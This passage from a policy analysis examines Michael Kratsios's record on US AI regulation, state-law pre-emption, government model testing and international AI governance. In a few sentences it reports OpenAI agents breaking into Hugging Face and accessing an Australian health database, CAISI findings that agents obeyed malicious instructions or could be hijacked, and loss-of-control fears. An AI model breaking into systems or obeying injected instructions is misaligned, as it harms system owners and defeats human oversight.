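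Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley, argued that failing to deal with misuse would itself become "a serious impediment to the development of AI". Kratsios partly agreed, telling the same hearing that people need to trust AI models and that testing would help. Rules can therefore speed adoption as well as slow it, and he offered no evidence about which effect was larger for the state laws he opposed.

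Other Democrats said the administration was damaging American competitiveness. Haley Stevens of Michigan criticised a proposal to cut $325 million from NIST. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina asked why the Commerce Department had cancelled a $285 million institute in her district that used AI to improve chip manufacturing. Kratsios said he knew no details. Mathews noted that in Austin, Kratsios had praised the work of American researchers less than an hour after the Education Department froze $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard.

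The sale of advanced chips to China is harder to reconcile with his argument that China's progress is urgent enough to justify overriding state laws. In Austin he called for strict export controls so that the United States would "stop helping a rival catch up". In January he defended letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. He said that Nvidia's best chips remained off limits, that exports could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, and that Chinese companies could not use the H200s in data centres abroad. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, replied that the chips were good enough to help design nuclear or biological weapons. Kratsios answered that China already had chips that could do such work.

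### The request for information

In late September 2025, OSTP began looking for rules to remove by asking the public which federal regulations were hindering AI. Kratsios told the House subcommittee that the aim was to "relieve innovators of undue regulatory burdens" while protecting the public interest. He had already promised Senator Marsha Blackburn that he would send her committee a summary of the obstructive rules.

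Khosla, Fisher and Randolph (2025), in *OSTP’s Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI*, called this "precisely the wrong question". They argued that Congress had created OSTP to give the president accurate scientific advice, but that it was seeking support for a conclusion it had already reached. They wanted it to withdraw the request and ask instead how the law should change to deal with AI's dangers. They also accused OSTP of inconsistency for demanding high standards of evidence from government science while trying to deregulate an industry whose products, they said, mostly could not meet those standards.

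Their article describes four sets of responses:

- The American Council on Education, which represents universities, asked for human oversight and strong privacy protections.
- The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, warned of scams, fake pornography, wrongful arrests and lethal weapons. It proposed enforceable rules in tiers.
- A coalition of civil rights groups wanted AI used in housing and lending to be fair and open to inspection.
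- Some individuals wanted legal ownership of their personal data.

Khosla and colleagues did not say how many comments OSTP received, how many they read or how they chose their examples. They quoted no company that had complained about a rule, although the request invited such complaints. Their examples show that some serious organisations wanted more protection, but do not show what most respondents thought. Their better evidence of public opinion was a Gallup poll, which found that 80 per cent of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

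All three authors worked at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which presses for safeguards on AI. Randolph was an associate director who coordinated its statements to Congress and federal agencies. Khosla, a lawyer studying for a further degree, and Fisher, an undergraduate in theology, were on placements there. Their article is advocacy, but its main objection is sound. An agency that asks only what rules cost will hear little about the harm they prevent. But asking for comments does not repeal any rules, and an agency that wants to repeal one normally has to publish a proposal and take comments on that too.

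### The SANDBOX Act

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a product under relaxed rules while officials watch the results. Kratsios's favourite example is a first-term programme for commercial drones. He told the Senate hearing that the programme had produced the data the Federal Aviation Administration needed to write rules for flights beyond the operator's sight.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, used that hearing to announce a similar scheme for AI. Under his SANDBOX Act, a company that develops or uses AI could ask the government to waive or modify a federal regulation in its way. The government could grant the request for two years under a written agreement that set out the company's duty to limit risks to health and consumers. Other laws, such as those on fraud and negligence, would still apply.

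OSTP would set up and run the programme. This would be a large change for an office that now mostly advises and coordinates. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, doubted that it was the right office for the job. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Kratsios whether he would be waving a wand every day, "saying no and yes". He said no, "that sits with the agencies". He supported the bill's aims and offered to work with Cruz on making sandboxes law, but did not commit to its details.

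A regulatory sandbox is a milder form of deregulation than repeal, because the waiver expires and regulators learn from the trial. Its value depends on who can refuse a waiver, because an agency such as the FDA knows far more than OSTP about what could go wrong with a medical device.

### The order against state AI laws

The White House first tried to block state AI laws through Congress. In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. Congress then dropped similar language from the annual defence bill in December, according to McKenzie's *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy* (2026).

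Trump signed an executive order on 11 December instead. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains these main instructions:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and make states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, as far as the law allows.
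- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- Kratsios and David Sacks must draft a law for Congress that would pre-empt conflicting state laws.

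Trump could not repeal state laws by himself, because only federal law, such as an act of Congress or a regulation Congress has authorised, can override them. The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law. Lofgren told Kratsios that she thought the order itself was unconstitutional. Her case is stronger against the threat to broadband money, which Congress granted on its own conditions, than against the lawsuits, which the Justice Department can bring without the order.

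Kratsios stressed that the proposed law would leave in place state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. But these exceptions apply only to the draft law he and Sacks had to write. The order does not protect such rules from the task force or keep them off the commerce secretary's list.

### What he left unanswered

The order requires the commerce secretary to consult Kratsios on which laws are onerous, so Beyer asked him what in the Constitution let the director of OSTP overrule state legislatures. Kratsios said the responsibility was the commerce secretary's. Beyer then asked whether Kratsios would have a say in the criteria. He replied, "I think it's a process to be determined."

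Kratsios had avoided a similar question in September. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked who would decide which state laws were "prudent". Under the AI Action Plan, prudent laws should not cost a state federal money. Kratsios left the decision to the agencies. He would not promise that Michigan's money was safe despite its new law against the use of AI for sexual exploitation, saying that he did not control agencies' budgets.

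The order tells the commerce secretary to identify state laws that make AI models alter a "truthful output", so Foushee asked Kratsios what counted as one. He referred her to a White House budget office memorandum and said he was not familiar with its details. That memorandum covers the AI that federal agencies buy, not state laws.

Kratsios was right that the final decisions were not his, but the order made him an adviser on them. A month after Trump signed it, he could not or would not describe a test that a state legislature could use to tell whether its law was at risk.

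### What has happened since

The Justice Department set up its task force on time. In April 2026 it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, arguing that the state's law would in effect force companies to take race, sex and religion into account. Colorado replaced the law in May with a narrower one, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuit probably added to the pressure to replace the law, but Colorado had already postponed the original after heavy criticism from industry.

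In July the FTC asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to pre-empt state law.

The White House published its legislative proposals on 20 March, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Kratsios told Boorstin in May that he wanted "only one law" and hoped Congress would pass it in 2026. He also wanted the law to include a new federal rule requiring technology companies to give parents tools to control what their children see and how AI interacts with them.

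By the end of November Congress had not passed such a law, and the leading bill had moved away from what he wanted. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan called for the federal rules to be a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Under her proposal, companies would still face different rules in different states, which Kratsios has been trying to prevent.

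The November elections made his version less likely. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. They will be able to demand documents from OSTP and call Kratsios to testify. Before the vote, Democrats on the House science committee hoped to reverse the "damage" the White House had done to science while still working with Republicans on shared priorities, according to FYI, the news service that published McKenzie's report. At the January hearing, Lofgren had announced an investigation of Grok and invited Republicans to join it.

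## Whether he neglects catastrophic risk

Kratsios's dislike of broad AI laws matters more if AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics who think it could have an argument with three premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or loss of control.
2. Preventing this requires governments to test the most capable models or agree on international rules.
3. Kratsios resists both.

Anyone who accepts all three premises should conclude that Kratsios is obstructing necessary precautions. He accepts part of the first, and he objects much more to international rules than to testing.

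### What he says about the danger

Kratsios agrees that people can misuse AI. He told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that improper use could weaken deterrence, have destabilising effects and strengthen systems of political control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He was dismissive of threats to humanity's survival, listing "so-called existential risk" with social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations that endangered progress.

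Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, had spoken earlier in the same meeting. He said that AI might surpass most people at most mental tasks in as little as five years, and that scientists still did not know how to build systems that would reliably follow instructions and not harm people. He believed that if AI became more capable than humans without guarantees of safety, it could permanently escape everyone's control. He asked governments to plan for such outcomes "even if their probability is small".

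Kratsios thanked Bengio for his briefing but did not answer this argument. Bengio's case does not depend on catastrophe being likely, so calling the fear ideological does not rebut it. Kratsios needed to show either that the chance is negligible or that the precautions would do more harm than good. He came closer to the second when he said that over-regulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that AI will serve "tyranny and conquest". Bengio also named concentrated power as one of three main risks, but he expected it to come from the companies and countries with the best models. Kratsios offered no evidence that regulators were the greater threat.

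### Testing at NIST

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute at NIST in 2023 to test frontier models and work out how to test them better. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The next month Kratsios said NIST should return to measurement and standards instead of evaluating safety.

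A laboratory can measure how often a chatbot gives useful help with making a toxin without judging whether the chatbot is safe enough to release. Kratsios may have objected only to NIST making that safety judgement. But someone has to make it, and sector-specific regulation leaves no obvious agency to do so for a general-purpose model.

The AI Action Plan, whose introduction Kratsios signed that same month, gives NIST more to do than his remark suggests. It includes recommendations that:

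- CAISI should work with developers to test frontier models for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons.
- Laboratories with federal research money should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.
- OSTP should bring government and industry together so that DNA suppliers can share information about suspicious customers.
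- The Pentagon's advanced research agency should lead work on understanding how AI systems reach their outputs and on controlling them.

Of the four recommendations, only the one on DNA suppliers gives the leading role to Kratsios's own office. Together, the four make it hard to accuse him of ignoring catastrophic risk entirely. They deal with misuse more thoroughly than with loss of control, which the plan treats mainly as a subject for research. None of them would let the government stop a company from releasing a model that failed a test.

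CAISI continued to test for dangers under its new name. In 2025 its researchers found flaws that could have let an attacker take control of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and OpenAI fixed them. In September that year CAISI reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. This finding also helped the administration's campaign to persuade other countries to buy American AI.

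The centre has been less stable since. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no stated reason. The centre later became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Testers who answer to politicians may find it harder to publish results that would embarrass a favoured company or slow a release. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, so Lutnick, not Kratsios, is formally responsible for it.

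### The order of 2 June 2026

The administration moved further towards government testing in 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that it would limit the release of its Mythos Preview model. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the model's ability to find and exploit software security flaws alarmed officials enough that the White House reversed course and backed some safety measures.

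Trump nearly abandoned the idea. He cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the text, Newsday reported, and told journalists that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Earlier drafts had given the government 90 days of access to new models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30. Its text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains these main instructions on AI and security:

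- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency must develop a classified way of measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- The same agencies must design a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government early access to those models.
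- The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse in which officials, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure find software flaws and coordinate repairs.
- The attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The order sets no penalty for developers that decline to take part, and Trump wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. The 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to other "trusted partners", which may be some time before the public gets it.

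The testing covers only cyber capabilities. The ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model a covered frontier model. Early access shortly before release also does little about a model that escapes control during development or testing, the kind of accident that most worries people who fear loss of control.

Kratsios has a minor part in the order and leads none of the work. As the president's assistant for science and technology, he is one of the officials the lead agencies must consult on the design of the tests and the voluntary scheme. The NSA's director must also consult him on which models to designate. NIST, too, has only a consulting role, and the order assigns classified testing to an intelligence agency instead. That fits his wish to keep NIST out of judging safety, but it does not show that he asked for this arrangement.

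David Sacks, who had already given up his White House post, had the best-documented influence on the order. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported, from a source familiar with the talks, that Sacks secured the 30-day limit and the restriction to advanced models. He also kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it to be compulsory. The order does not show what Kratsios advised on any of these points.

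Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who had questioned Kratsios about state laws in January, said Trump's order still let companies release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review" (JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*). He was criticising the order, not Kratsios. Outsiders have had trouble judging whether the order's framework meets his objection. The administration had finished it by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this to reporters gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

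### Two speeches to the Security Council

Kratsios has been firmer about international rules. In his 2025 speech, he said the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He wanted countries to build their own AI systems with American technology and to cooperate through "dealmaking and diplomacy". He repeated the rejection at an AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 and said AI could not bring a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

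He returned to the Council on 23 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government database of health statistics.

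Bengio told the UN Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). This time the heads of two leading AI companies supported much of his case. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, work out how to verify what models can do, and set common standards for testing them for misuse and loss of control. Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that international cooperation would be necessary.

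Kratsios replied that fears of losing control of AI were "not a reason to pause" work on it, nor a reason to create new international bodies. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

His position on binding rules had hardly changed in a year, but his reasons for it had. In 2025 he treated existential risk as an ideological fixation. In 2026 he argued that worries about losing control did not justify a pause or a new international structure, a view compatible with taking the danger seriously. His warning about drift also implied that some dialogue was acceptable. This shift brings him closer to a real disagreement with Bengio about remedies. It may reflect the events of 2026 more than a change of mind, since he had used the older language in New Delhi only seven months before.

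Part of his objection is to the UN regulating AI, which it was not doing. In August 2025 the General Assembly had created a scientific panel, which Bengio now co-chairs, and an annual discussion of AI governance. Neither can impose rules on countries. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said it was "a misrepresentation" to claim that the UN was getting into the regulation of AI, according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. He said regulation would stay with sovereign states.

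But some officials did want binding rules. At the 2025 meeting Kratsios addressed, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and a legally binding ban on weapons that kill without human control. Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework for developing and using AI. Such proposals would limit what the United States could do if they were adopted, so it was reasonable for Kratsios to oppose them early if he thought them harmful.

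He was less convincing when he treated global governance and centralised control as the same thing. Countries can agree on common tests and still leave each government to apply them. Amodei's request for common standards could work this way, and the OECD principles that Kratsios welcomed in 2019 already left enforcement to each country.

Paul Steidler defended the 2025 speech in *The National Interest*. The summary in the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praises Kratsios for telling the UN, in under five minutes and in a "respectful but firm tone", that it would not dictate American AI policy. This defence of national sovereignty explains why an American official might refuse international control even of a dangerous technology, but not how the United States would protect itself from an accident in another country.

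### China and shared risks

China took the opposite position in both years. In 2025 its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke just before Kratsios. He wanted the UN to play a central role in governing AI and said that AI must remain under human control. At the 2026 meeting China again called for shared global governance, while the United States rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

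China's proposals also served its interests. Ma asked countries to reject "decoupling", the cutting of supply chains and "artificially imposed technological barriers", which would include the American limits on chip exports. Kratsios therefore had reason to suspect that global governance on China's terms would weaken controls he supports. That is a reason to bargain over the terms, but it does not rule out a worthwhile agreement.

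He did favour talking to China directly. Three days before the 2026 meeting, he told Fox News that dialogue with China about AI was essential and that its main purpose should be to avoid shared risks, according to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview based on a Business Insider report. Wanting to avoid shared risks from AI is hard to reconcile with dismissing those risks as ideology.

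The two governments have since reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". The deal fits Kratsios's preference for agreements between governments over new international bodies, but he was one of several officials working on AI, and there is no public evidence that he negotiated it. Such a deal can help each side avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. It is a much smaller step than the common testing standards Amodei requested, because it applies after something has gone wrong.

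### Leaving safety to the companies

Kratsios's other remedy is for companies to restrain themselves. In the same Fox News interview, he said that any company that believed its technology was unsafe could stop without being forced to. He added that the government had enough tools to deal with such problems and had used them before.

He was answering company leaders who had called for a slowdown while continuing to compete. Amodei had written earlier that month that the Hugging Face attack had convinced him the industry needed to slow down. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet, and he called for independent safety monitors inside laboratories and stronger regulation. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. It was fair for Kratsios to ask why they did not act on their own fears. PBS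 News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that some experts and former government evaluators also thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

But a company that stops alone removes only its own contribution to the danger. Its competitors can continue, and may gain its customers and staff, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. The usual solution is rules that apply to all of them. The public would also bear much of the harm from a catastrophe, so a company may set its acceptable level of risk too high.

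Kratsios's advice also conflicts with his case against regulation. He has argued that slowing American AI helps China. If so, a voluntary halt by Anthropic or OpenAI would help China too, and he should want to discourage it. If the United States can tolerate one of its leading developers stopping, it can probably also tolerate a safety test that delays a release by a few weeks.

Sacks made a similar case with less sympathy for the fears. He said developers were responsible for making their products safe and concern about AI harming people was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The White House put this approach into practice on 29 September with the safety accord that Vance praised. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators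 and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws, according to Basu's (2026) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". Outside evaluators could catch some dangers that a company has reason to overlook, if companies let them see enough and act on what they find. The accord gives the government no legal means of making companies do either.

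### Who makes the charge

Few critics have accused Kratsios by name of neglecting catastrophic risk. Gill came closest, but he complained that Kratsios had misdescribed the UN's work. Pedro Sánchez, Spain's prime minister, defended international cooperation the day after the 2025 speech, seemingly in response.

Others had different targets. Bengio addressed governments in general. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) criticised the administration and contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the attitude of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Among legislators, Bill Foster raised the danger of nuclear and biological weapons with Kratsios in January, but he was objecting to chip sales that Trump had approved.
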